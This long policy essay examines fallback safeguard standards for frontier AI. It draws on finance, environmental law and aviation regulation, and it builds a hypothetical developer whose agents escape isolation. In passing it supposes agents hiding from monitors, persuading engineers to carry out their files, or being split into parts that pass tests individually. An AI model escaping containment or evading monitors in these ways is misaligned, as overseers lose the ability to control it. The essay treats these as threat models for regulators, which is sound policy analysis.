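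In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its tests had not established that the model could do so. The safeguards include automatic filters against help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic described the step as precautionary and provisional, and said it might relax the safeguards if it later found that the model was below this level of capability.

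In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5 the following month, and paused work on Astra in August 2026 for similar reasons.

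These decisions show that a default can work in frontier AI without a reliable estimate of the risk. The companies had written the stricter safeguards in advance, so they could apply them when doubt arose. If Tarn's capability claim came into doubt, its product could move to a similar published set of safeguards, with tighter filters and better security, while evaluators repeated the tests.

However, the developer decides when it can rule something out, and a company in a hurry may do so on weak evidence. The default also determines only which safeguards apply, much as the EU's presumption about models above 10²⁵ operations determines which duties apply, and doesn't show that those safeguards are strong enough. It also depends on a sensible threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" for biological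 weapons identifies the right worry but is not quantified well enough for consistent enforcement.

### What AI risk models cannot yet supply

To do better than this default, a regulator would need to estimate risks. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the obstacles to doing so, focusing on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control. These obstacles largely rule out a standard like the insurers' formula for now.

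Insurers can consult decades of loss data, but records of AI incidents are patchy, partly because developers tend to publicise successes rather than failures. These records often omit which tools or abilities the system used, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. Estimates of the damage from the same type of event also vary widely between sources, so even a modeller with historical data may struggle to test a risk model against it.

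Test scores can indicate that a model has an ability, but not how often people would misuse it or how much harm would follow. Expert judgement can help, and other industries use it when they have little data, but Jackson and colleagues note that experts also need some real data to calibrate their estimates. To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers need to know how well attackers do without it, which will get harder as fewer attackers work without AI.

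One method the paper describes estimates a risk by multiplying the frequency of attempts, their chance of success and the harm they would cause. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of 27. A regulator could not defend a one-in-200 standard with that much uncertainty. There is also no agreed structure for the calculation, and if two groups model the same scenario differently, their results are hard to compare.

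The correlations are even harder. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs, as in the insurers' formula, and ten quantities form 45. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. This matters in Tarn's case because an agent that is better at finding security flaws may also be better at hiding from the monitor, so one improvement could weaken two safeguards.

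This also changes how much protection several cautious assumptions provide together. Suppose a standard covers five safeguards, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being weaker than assumed. If those chances are independent, all five will be weaker than assumed in only about one case in three million (0.05⁵). If one underlying ability defeats all five, that could happen in one case in 20.

Finally, frontier AI systems change faster than anyone can calibrate a risk model for them. The impact studies for insurers took five years, and developers would replace their models many times in that period. A regulator can therefore write a fixed standard now, but it cannot attach a credible probability to the risk that remains.

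Requiring isolated machines and approved commands assumes, as a precaution, that every agent would try to escape and that every command could be harmful. This is a defensible starting point, but the regulator can test it by drafting alternatives using other methods and seeing where they differ.

### A fallback based on the industry average

To mark up an average, the regulator needs something it can measure at every developer, which could be the share of harmful commands that a monitoring system misses. Suppose the regulator hides the same set of harmful commands in long tasks at six developers, and their monitors miss 2 per cent on average. With a mark-up of 30 per cent, the default miss rate would be 2.6 per cent. A developer whose safety case had failed would have to use that figure, even if its own tests gave a lower one.

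The regulator could turn the figure into a limit on how much the agents may do:

commands allowed = harmful commands tolerated / (rate of harmful commands × share missed)

Suppose agents in these tests issue one harmful command in every 10,000, and the regulator will tolerate one undetected harmful command a month. Under the default miss rate of 2.6 per cent, Tarn's agents could issue 1 / (0.0001 × 0.026), or about 385,000 commands a month. Under the 1 per cent miss rate in Tarn's own safety case, the limit would have been a million. If Tarn refused to let anyone run the test, the regulator could apply the worst company's miss rate, as the EU does for goods of unknown origin.

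Tarn could keep using its agents under this standard, and it could calculate the limit beforehand. But if an audit showed that Tarn's monitor missed 3 per cent, the default would be too lenient. Six companies are also far too few for a reliable estimate of how bad the worst monitor might be. The EU wanted more than 30 data points before using a 90th percentile.

More seriously, the formula counts all harmful commands equally. Deleting a test file counts the same as opening a route to the internet, and the regulator may have set its tolerance with the first in mind. The average would also miss any weakness that all six companies shared. If they used the same faulty isolation software, all six could report good monitoring scores the day before the escape. If the test involved no engineers, agents that are unusually good at persuading engineers might behave no worse than average.

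A marked-up average is therefore a reasonable fallback for a known defect in Tarn's monitoring, where each missed command does little harm. Relying on it after an escape would be unsafe.

### A fallback based on Tarn's own history

Suppose the regulator had accepted three configurations of Tarn's agents during the year:

| Accepted in | Model and tools | Network | Relies on the isolation software? |
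|---|---|---|---|
| January | Older model that can edit files and run programs | No physical connection | No |
| May | Same model, which can also download software packages | Restricted connection | Yes |
| September | Current model, which can also work on longer tasks | Restricted connection | Yes |

The escape happens in November. The rule should return Tarn to the latest accepted configuration whose safety case does not rely on the failed claim, which is January's. Returning to the last accepted configuration, May's, would leave the same flaw in place. To apply the rule, the regulator needs a list of the premises each safety case depended on. Tarn would have to supply that list with every safety case, because nobody could reliably reconstruct it on the night of an escape.

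At first the regulator may not know what failed. If so, it should have Tarn return to the configuration that avoids all the premises in doubt, and let Tarn restore later configurations as investigators clear those premises. Tarn must keep the older model and the disconnected machines for this purpose, and should prove periodically that it can still run them.

January's configuration would let Tarn's engineers keep doing useful work without approving every command. Unlike an untried standard, it also has a record of real use. But that record covers only the tasks Tarn gave its agents in January. If Tarn used the older model for much harder tasks, with new prompts and tools, the old evidence would no longer apply. The fallback therefore has to restore January's limits on use as well as its software.

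If the September tests underestimated the current model, the same tests may also have underestimated the older one, so the regulator should have someone repeat them soon. In the meantime, a disconnected machine gives some protection that does not depend on how well the model can attack networks. It would not stop an agent from persuading an engineer to carry its files out of the building.

A developer with its first agent has no earlier configuration to return to, and for some systems every earlier safety case will rest on the same failed premise. Those developers would have to use the isolated machines and approved commands, or switch their agents off if the regulator had judged that standard inadequate for those agents.

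## What a conservative default does to incentives

Once a regulator has published its fallback standard, Tarn can work out what it would lose if its safety case failed. It may spend more on evidence to avoid that loss. It may also keep quiet when an engineer finds a flaw in the containment, or redesign its agents so that the rules no longer cover them. A harsher fallback strengthens the incentive to do all three, so the regulator can't get the behaviour it wants just by making the fallback as harsh as possible.

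### Rules that companies try to escape

Lawyers call a deliberately unattractive fallback a penalty default. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Much of contract law consists of rules that apply when a contract leaves something out. Ayres and Gertner noticed that some of these rules are worse than anything the parties would have chosen, which gives at least one party a reason to raise the subject and write a better clause.

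Their main example is an English case from 1854. A shipper was late delivering a new crankshaft to a mill, and the miller sued for the profits he had lost. The court held that a shipper is liable for such losses only if it knew about the special circumstances. Millers would prefer a rule that always covered their losses, but then a miller with an unusually large amount at stake could say nothing and leave the shipper with the risk. Under the court's rule, he has to speak up if he wants protection, and the shipper can then charge more or take more care.

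Karkkainen (2006) applied the idea to pollution and wildlife in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*. In his version, a harsh rule applies unless the company gets approval for an alternative, which should ideally protect the environment at least as well. To win approval, the company has to disclose what it knows and may have to find out things nobody knows yet. This makes sense if the company can get the information more easily than the regulator.

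California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, is his model case. A business must give "clear and reasonable warning" to anyone it exposes to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm. The duty doesn't apply if the business can show that the risk is insignificant, which for cancer means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and both the state and private citizens can sue. A factory may not know who breathes its fumes, so it can't be sure it has warned everyone it must warn.

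Under Proposition 65, a business doesn't have to warn anyone if it stays below a numerical limit set by a state agency. Polluters therefore wanted the agency to set limits and had a reason to supply the data, whereas under ordinary regulation a polluter may gain by withholding data that the agency needs to write a rule. California set nearly 300 limits this way. David Roe, one of the law's drafters, credits the law with an 85 per cent fall in emissions of carcinogens to the air between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 per cent nationally. However, other regulations and changing attitudes in industry may explain part of the difference.

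A fallback for AI could reverse the burden of proof in a similar way. Developers often benefit from delay now, because their models keep running while officials look for evidence of danger. If Tarn's agents had to stay on isolated machines until Tarn produced evidence of safety, delay would cost Tarn money instead. But Proposition 65 relied on toxicologists who could turn data into a limit, whereas an AI regulator might receive thousands of test results and still not know how likely another escape was.

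A harsh rule doesn't lead people to produce information if an exemption is too hard to get. The US Endangered Species Act restricts landowners from damaging the habitat of a listed species. Since 1982, landowners have been able to obtain an exemption by submitting a conservation plan, but for years few did. Plans were expensive, officials had wide discretion to refuse them, and enforcement was so patchy that going ahead without an exemption was often safe.

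Under the Clinton administration, officials used the possible listing of the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, to threaten development across much of southern California. Landowners and local governments negotiated regional plans that set aside thousands of acres. By September 2001, more than 360 conservation plans covered 30 million acres.

Some landowners complained that the negotiations looked like extortion, and Karkkainen admits that the two can be hard to tell apart. An official who can put Tarn's agents on isolated machines could demand concessions that have nothing to do with containment. The US Clean Air Act offers a partial safeguard. States write their own pollution plans, and the federal government imposes one if a state's plan is inadequate, but the law sets numerical air quality targets that a state's plan has to meet. An AI developer should likewise be able to look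 up what it has to show to leave the fallback.

Karkkainen thinks polluters and states fear these defaults partly because they can't predict the consequences. That unpredictability conflicts with a main advantage of writing a fallback beforehand, which is that the developer can calculate its cost. For frontier AI, a predictable fallback seems better to me, because a developer that imagines an unlimited loss has a strong reason to hide defects, and the regulator depends on hearing about them early.

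### When the firm chooses how to measure its risk

A miller who wants compensation only has to reveal his likely losses. A bank using its own model, or a developer writing its own safety case, also chooses the measurement method. Three theoretical papers examine the consequences of that choice for banks.

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, assumes that a bank must hold more capital if it reports more risk, and that supervisors have limited ability to catch or punish dishonest banks. A risky bank can then hold less capital by reporting that it is safe. Blum finds that supervisors may need to add a leverage limit, which does not depend on risk, to make banks report truthfully.

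A leverage limit works in two ways. Suppose a risky bank should hold €8 million of capital but holds only €2 million because it has reported that it is safe. If it then loses €10 million, its owners lose €2 million and its creditors or the taxpayer lose the other €8 million. A limit that required €5 million of capital would raise the owners' share of the loss to €5 million, so they would have less to gain from taking risks at other people's expense. It would also leave the bank with enough capital to pay a €4 million fine, which it could not pay with only €2 million.

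Tarn's owners also have limited liability, so they cannot lose more than the company is worth even if its agents do $1 trillion of damage. A minimum set of safeguards would reduce what Tarn could save by exaggerating its model's safety, because Tarn would have to pay for those safeguards anyway. But safeguards such as isolated machines would not give the owners more to lose or provide money for a fine. For that, a regulator would have to require something like a deposit that Tarn forfeits if it conceals a defect.

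Crude limits can also push banks towards riskier assets, but two studies suggest that this danger is manageable when the limits are moderate. *Leverage ratio requirement, credit allocation and bank stability* (Kiema and Jokivuolle, 2011) presents a model in which a 3 per cent limit hardly changes the interest rates or volumes of low-risk or high-risk loans. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (Grill, Lang and Smith) uses data on a large sample of EU banks and estimates that a leverage requirement would make highly indebted banks significantly less likely to fail.

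Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, is more sceptical of crude limits. He assumes that a bank can choose among several risk models and that the regulator doesn't know which is right, so the bank has a reason to pick one that lowers its capital requirement. He calls this a "hidden model" problem and distinguishes it from model risk, the chance that a model is wrong by accident.

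Tighter rules can backfire when firms understate their risks. Suppose an accurate model gives a bank risk-weighted assets of €100 million and an optimistic one gives €50 million. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the optimistic model lets the bank hold €4 million less capital. If the regulator suspects that models are optimistic and raises the requirement to 12 per cent, the difference grows to €6 million, and more banks will be tempted to use optimistic models. *Rational blinders* warns that tighter requirements alone may spread such models. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it doubled the safeguards for AI models that developers rate as dangerous but never checked the ratings.

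In the published version of *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, the supervisor can audit banks' risk models, but audits cost money. The best policy makes the capital requirement depend less on reported risk than it ideally would. A model that understates risk then saves the bank less, so the supervisor can audit less often. For AI, this supports using a few broad levels of safeguards rather than a finely graded scale on which every small improvement in a test score saves the developer money. However, a developer just above a boundary between broad levels gains a lot by getting below it.

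The 2015 version also recommends penalising banks that claimed to be low-risk and then suffered abnormal losses. Colliard finds this powerful, but says it needs amending when the uncertainty concerns rare, extreme losses. The Basel multiplier for bad forecasts has a similar purpose, and *Market Risks, Internal Models, and Optimal Regulation* derives necessary conditions for banks facing it to report their risks without distortion. A penalty imposed after an AI catastrophe would come too late, but a regulator could impose one after near misses. If Tarn had called an escape practically impossible, it should face a larger penalty after the escape than a developer that had admitted a moderate risk and paid for alarms.

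Blum thinks leverage limits, which ignore risk, may be necessary for honest reporting. The 2015 version of Colliard's paper finds them counterproductive, though the published version discusses them as one possible answer. The disagreement seems to depend on how the firm can cheat and what the supervisor can do about it, so a floor may not make AI safety cases more honest.

In *Regulating a model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) assume that a bank can produce several models and choose which to reveal. The regulator can find the others by monitoring the bank, but more monitoring leads the bank to produce less information, since it can no longer keep an unfavourable model to itself.

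Intensive monitoring is still the best policy when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from producing more information, but the choice is harder when the gain is moderate. A bank that gains a great deal will presumably build the models whatever the regulator does, and if it gains very little, monitoring can't discourage much useful work.

Tarn needs to know whether its agents can escape, because an escape would also ruin its business. The regulator can therefore inspect all of its containment tests without much fear that Tarn will stop running them. Tests of whether the product could help someone build a biological weapon have less commercial value, so the regulator would have to require them as well as inspect the results. Other experiments, such as studies of why its agents are so persuasive, are useful to Tarn but not essential. If every result could lead to new restrictions,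 Tarn might cancel these experiments, and neither side would learn about the danger.

### How harsh should the fallback be?

A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and isn't from the papers above, shows how these motives conflict. Let F be what a developer loses, in millions of dollars, if the regulator moves it to the fallback standard. With the developer's present evidence, its safety case has a 0.6 chance of holding. It could spend another $20 million on better evidence and raise that chance to 0.9.

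If every defect eventually comes to light, the developer's expected costs are

without better evidence: 0.4 × F

with better evidence: 20 + 0.1 × F

Producing better evidence is worthwhile for the developer if 0.3 × F is more than 20, so F has to exceed 66.7. If the fallback is milder than that, the developer does better to risk the fallback than to produce better evidence.

Now suppose the developer finds a defect that the regulator doesn't know about. If it discloses the defect, it loses F. If it conceals the defect, the regulator has a chance q of finding out, and the developer then loses F plus a penalty P for concealment. It therefore discloses if

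F < q × (F + P)

which is the same as

F < qP / (1 − q)

| Chance of detection (q) | Penalty for concealment (P) | Developer discloses if F is below | Values of F that achieve both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | 50 | None |
| 0.25 | 250 | 83.3 | 66.7 to 83.3 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 100 | 66.7 to 100 |

In the first row, any fallback harsh enough to make better evidence worthwhile also makes the developer hide its defects. The regulator cannot solve this by adjusting the fallback, but it can raise the penalty or the chance of detection. With a penalty of 150, a detection rate of 31 per cent would be just enough.

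The regulator could still get better evidence in the first row by making the fallback very harsh. If F is above about 117, even a concealed defect costs the developer more than 66.7 on average, so the evidence is worth buying. But the developer would hide any remaining defects, so the regulator would see heavy safety spending and no reported problems whether or not any existed.

Existing penalties in American states are far too small to deter concealment. If the penalty were $1 million and the state detected 40 per cent of defects, a developer would hide any defect that would trigger a fallback costing it more than about $670,000. If the penalty were €300 million, the most that the EU could fine a company with €10 billion in sales, that threshold would be €100 million, even if regulators detected only 25 per cent of defects.

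The same fixed standard also produces a different F for every developer. Isolated machines might cost a company whose agents sort invoices $5 million, and cost Tarn $200 million. No single standard can suit the incentives of both, and a regulator that weakened the standard for Tarn to encourage disclosure would be weakening it where the danger was greatest. It is better to set the standard for safety and then adjust the penalty. The formula gives a minimum of

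P > F × (1 − q) / q

The penalty has to be more than three times what the developer would lose by reverting if the detection rate is 25 per cent, and more than one and a half times if it is 40 per cent.

This makes it worth spending money on detection. Random audits, protection for employees who report defects, and assessors who can read a company's internal messages would all help. Leniency towards developers that report promptly can also help, because it widens the gap between what a developer loses by confessing and what it loses by getting caught. But a developer that lost less than 66.7 for reporting its own defect would no longer have enough reason to buy the better evidence.

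The analysis so far assumes that the developer knows about its defect, but it may prefer not to know. Suppose the loss from the fallback (F) is 80, the chance that the regulator finds the defect (q) is 0.4, and the penalty for concealment (P) is 150. A developer that finds a defect loses 80 if it reports it and an average of 0.4 × (80 + 150) = 92 if it conceals it, so it does better to report. A developer that never looks has nothing to conceal, so it loses 80 only if the regulator finds the defect, or 0.4 × 80 = 32 on average. The regulator can close this gap by specifying certain tests and treating a missing test as concealment, which would raise the average loss from not looking to 92.

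Nobody knows q for frontier AI, and real companies don't calculate this neatly. An engineer who finds a defect may care more about the danger than about F, and a manager who hears about it may care more about a release date.

### What banks did with their own models

Evidence on how firms behave under such rules is limited. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) studies how regulators should set capital requirements and penalties together. It cites only two empirical studies of internal models for market risk, although the largest trading portfolios run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Research on ordinary lending provides further evidence.

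Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks that began to use their own estimates of default risk after new rules took effect in 2007. The banks introduced their models in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the models with loans still under the fixed rules. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016) reports that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than the actual default rates. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules but required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

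An AI regulator could look for the same kind of inconsistency. If Tarn says in its safety case that its agents are poor at breaking into networks, but its sales staff recommend them to security companies for that task, the regulator should ask which account Tarn believes. The regulator could not measure the average bias of safety cases as the economists measured the bias of loan estimates, because the economists had many loans and knew which had defaulted.

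Banks seem to understate their risk more when they are under financial pressure. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng studied 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2012. They counted exceptions, the days when a bank lost more than the amount its model estimated it would exceed on only one day in a hundred. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.3 more exceptions in the next quarter. An accurate model should produce only about 0.6 per quarter.

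Turbulent markets could cause both the fall in equity and the exceptions, without any dishonesty. To check, the economists used a point in the Basel rules where the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and found further support for their explanation. By analogy, the study suggests that a regulator should look hardest at a developer that is short of money or about to lose its lead. But AI developers have no capital ratio to protect, and nobody has tested whether commercial pressure distorts their safety cases in the same way.

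In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos compared banks' risk estimates without knowing the true risk. They used American loans that several banks had made jointly, so each bank had to estimate the default risk of the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a whole portfolio, the differences were as large as one percentage point, which could improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

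A regulator could copy this design by asking evaluation teams from several developers to test the same model. If Tarn's team consistently rated it safer than the others did, the regulator would have a reason to discount Tarn's ratings of its own models. But the disagreement can also come from an honest difference in methods, and teams that all rely on the same flawed test can agree on a wrong rating.

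The European Central Bank's review of internal models, completed in 2021, covered models that supervisors had already approved. Inspectors carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 per cent. If the errors had been random, corrections in both directions would have largely cancelled out. But the inspectors may have looked harder for errors that favoured the banks, so the increase doesn't prove that the banks had misled anyone.

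Of the four, the review is the best evidence that an approved assessment can still be unsound. It also shows how much inspection a regulator must do before it can use the fallback. An AI regulator would need similar access and skill but wouldn't have the detailed rules that bank inspectors use to judge a model.

These studies show that firms bias their own assessments in their favor when money depends on them, but none tests whether the threat of reverting to a fixed standard makes firms more honest. The German study, for example, compares two groups of loans, and no bank in it lost permission to use its model. Proposition 65 comes closer to testing a penalty default, but it concerned chemicals that the state had already identified as dangerous.

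### How the default can backfire

The fallback may be cheaper than a safety case. Suppose Tarn spends $30 million a year keeping its safety case valid, while meeting the fixed standard would cost $12 million. Tarn would be tempted to let the case fail. If the standard is safe enough for Tarn's agents, the main loss is information, but if it isn't, the regulator would be letting Tarn save $18 million a year by running its agents under inadequate safeguards.

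Insurers need their supervisor's consent to go back to the formula, and the EU marks up its default carbon figures so that importers gain less by using them. An AI regulator could also require consent, but a mark-up would be harder to apply because there is no obvious way to increase a machine's isolation by a set percentage. The regulator could instead charge developers on the fallback for independent tests of their models. Tarn would then save less by using the fallback, and the testers would continue to study its agents.

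A threshold may also change how companies design their systems. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must write a long environmental impact statement before doing anything that would significantly affect the environment. To avoid the expense, agencies often add protective measures that bring a project's expected impact below "significant", which lets them write a much shorter assessment instead. Agencies make about 50,000 findings of no significant impact each year, and Karkkainen thinks a large fraction depend on such measures.

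This is a good outcome if the measures work, because the project does less damage. But the law doesn't clearly require an agency to carry out the measures it promised, and usually nobody checks the results. Karkkainen proposes that agencies monitor their projects afterwards and adjust the measures if the damage is worse than predicted.

Tarn could also get below a threshold by making its agents safer, such as by removing their network tools. But it could instead train a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations, or split one capable agent into several that each pass the tests and then work together. The regulator should therefore require developers to keep any feature that kept a system below the threshold, and test agents in the combinations people use. It also needs the power to apply the standard to a dangerous system below the threshold, as the European Commission can with general-purpose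 models. If many new models fall just below the threshold, the regulator should examine some of them.

The arrangement favours large companies. A $10 million safety case would be 2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, and 0.1 per cent for one with $10 billion. The smaller company may have to stay on the fallback permanently while its rival qualifies to leave it. Behn, Haselmann and Vig found something similar in Germany, where large banks obtained lower capital requirements by using their own models and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that stayed on the fixed rules.

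Proposition 65 exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees. That would be a poor rule for frontier AI, where a small company may run a very dangerous model. The law's numerical limits are a more useful precedent. Many factories couldn't carry out the complex risk assessments needed to prove that their pollution was insignificant, but they could comply with a limit once the state had set it. An AI regulator could similarly help small developers by running expensive tests at public cost, publishing parts of accepted safety cases for others to reuse, and requiring model suppliers to share the evidence their customers need. Small developers would still have to meet the same safety standard.

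A shared fallback can also spread one mistake to everyone who uses it. Suppose ten developers rely on the same isolation software, which has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A flaw would expose all ten at once. If each developer used different software with an independent 1 per cent chance of a flaw, it would be almost impossible for all ten to be exposed at once, but the chance that at least one was exposed would rise to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent.

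Variety is therefore useful when the harm grows with the number of developers that fail, and when the others can learn of one failure in time to respond. But if a single escape could cause an irreversible disaster, ten different products would give agents ten chances to find a flaw. The regulator could reduce both dangers by requiring every developer on the fallback to put two independently built barriers around its agents, although an agent that could beat the first might also beat the second.

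## Would the regulator apply the fallback, and in time?

A fallback standard influences Tarn only if Tarn expects the regulator to apply it. Before a safety case fails, the regulator has good reason to promise that it will. But once a safety case has failed, it is too late for the threat to prevent the defect, and the regulator will face pressure not to carry it out. Customers will complain, Tarn will warn that a foreign rival is catching up, and ministers may ask whether waiting a few more weeks would do any harm.

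Tarn's expected loss when its case fails is

r × F

where F is the cost of the fallback to Tarn and r is the chance that the regulator applies it. Suppose isolated machines would cost Tarn $200 million and the regulator is 90 per cent likely to order them. The expected loss is $180 million. If the only fallback were a complete shutdown costing $2 billion, and the regulator had a 5 per cent chance of ordering that, the expected loss would be $100 million. The shutdown is ten times as harsh but deters less.

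### Mild first steps and a severe last one

Ian Ayres, who helped develop the idea of penalty defaults, and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed an answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arranged a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, followed by a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts near the bottom, moves up if the company doesn't respond, and comes back down when it does.

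The regulator needs the mild steps because most companies will fix most problems when somebody points them out, and punishing a cooperative company immediately turns it into an opponent. Politicians and judges also won't let a regulator close a company over a missing test record, so a regulator whose only power is closure will do nothing about missing records.

The regulator needs the severe step because a company could otherwise put up with the milder ones. If the worst penalty were a $1 million fine, Tarn could ignore every letter and pay the fine. When a ban is a real possibility, Tarn has a reason to settle earlier, so the regulator seldom has to impose one.

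American state laws have the lower part of this pyramid and almost nothing above it. Anthropic's draft bill has a severe last step, but the government could reach it only by persuading a judge that a disaster was imminent. The EU has more of the steps in between, though the Commission has held its enforcement powers only since August. For Tarn, a fuller set might look like this:

| Step | What the regulator does | Reason to move up |
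|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for an explanation and a dated repair plan | Tarn misses a date |
| 2 | Adds restrictions for the known defect and bars new customers | The defect is larger than Tarn reported |
| 3 | Puts the affected system on the fixed standard | Tarn breaks the standard |
| 4 | Switches the affected system off | Tarn conceals evidence or restarts the system |
| 5 | Bars Tarn from running any frontier model | |

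Working up through the steps takes time, and an escaped agent could do damage before the regulator had sent its first letter. The regulator should therefore choose the starting step based on the danger, then decide what to do next based on Tarn's conduct. On the night of the escape, the regulator would go straight to step 3 or 4 for Tarn's agents, even if the company had behaved impeccably, but it would start at step 1 for a wrong date on a test record.

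### How to read the record in finance

The most direct test of credibility would be to compare how often European and British supervisors have forced an insurer or bank back to the standard calculation with how often they have used add-ons, agreed plans and voluntary returns. The number of forced reversions is hard to interpret without knowing how many firms failed to carry out their repair plans. Three forced reversions in ten years would make the threat very credible if only four firms had failed, but hardly credible if 60 had. A low number might also mean that firms repaired their models because they feared reversion. An AI regulator should publish how many repair plans have failed and what it did about each one.

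Supervisors act on a large scale when the remedy is mild, as the European Central Bank did in its review of banks' internal models. Under a harsher, automatic rule, a trading desk that fails an attribution test can no longer use its model. As the date for applying that rule approached, the EU suspended the consequence and Britain proposed a longer trial. Officials had respectable technical reasons, but a bank could reasonably conclude that harsh rules are negotiable until they take effect.

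### The cap on Boeing's production

Aviation provides a clearer case of a regulator imposing a crude and expensive limit. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in mid-air. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited Boeing to 38 Max planes a month so that the company would put safety and quality ahead of speed. Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls the cap unprecedented. Boeing had briefly built more than 50 a month before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

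The FAA held the limit at 38 for about 21 months and raised it to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026 it approved 47, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. Boeing first had to pass a final "capstone review", and FAA inspectors examined its production lines. Before the review began, Boeing had tested its system at 47 a month. The company plans further increases of five, about six months apart, and hopes to reach 63 eventually.

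By September, Boeing's own factories were limiting its output. The company was taking longer than expected to settle at 47 because wing production had lagged (Airways, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Boeing has also built a fourth production line for the Max, but in late November it still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from that line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

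In July 2026, after examining Boeing's safety for eight months, the FAA also let the company resume certifying that newly built 737 Max and 787 planes were fit to fly (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). This resembles letting Tarn return to its own safety case. The FAA decided separately how many planes Boeing could build and whether it could certify them. An AI regulator could likewise let Tarn run more agents before trusting it to judge their safety.

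The FAA's cap on Boeing's 737 Max production shows that a regulator can restrain a company of great economic importance for almost two years. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* explains that Boeing needed higher output to pay down its debt and compete with Airbus, so the limit mattered. But the cap was easier to sustain than a ban because Boeing could still sell 38 planes a month, and the danger was obvious to anyone who had heard about the panel. If Tarn's safety case failed because of a statistical error in its tests, few voters would understand why the regulator was interfering.

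Boeing's customers were also willing to wait. The company had orders for more than 6,200 planes in April 2026, and an airline ordering a new Max would not receive it until the 2030s. Tarn's customers could move to another model within weeks and might never return, so Tarn would fight a similar cap much harder.

An AI regulator could copy the cap by freezing a system at its present size, with no new customers, tools or agents. This would suit a product whose harm grows roughly in line with its use, but not agents that can escape, because plenty could still get out even if their number were halved.

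### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once imposed a fallback on itself through its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

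The promise had some effect while it was fairly easy to keep. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. It expected safeguards for later capability levels to be much harder to implement. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the unconditional promise to pause.

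Anthropic gave three reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so its public case for asking others to act was weak. Governments were moving slowly and had shifted their focus towards competitiveness. And some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the highest security level it defines for AI models "currently not possible" and expects developers to need help from national security agencies.

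These reasons rest on the argument that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, and it changed the policy before reaching the levels where it expected compliance to become very difficult. Two weeks earlier, it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

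Critics replied that a promise to pause is worthless if the company can withdraw it when pausing looks expensive. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens.

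The critics are right that Anthropic's promise was a weak constraint, since the company could release itself from it. But Anthropic is right that one company's promise can't solve a problem of competition. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* starts from the same problem and proposes an industry body under government supervision, like those that oversee American stock exchanges and brokers. This body could require every laboratory to undergo expert testing before a release, so no company would fall behind by complying.

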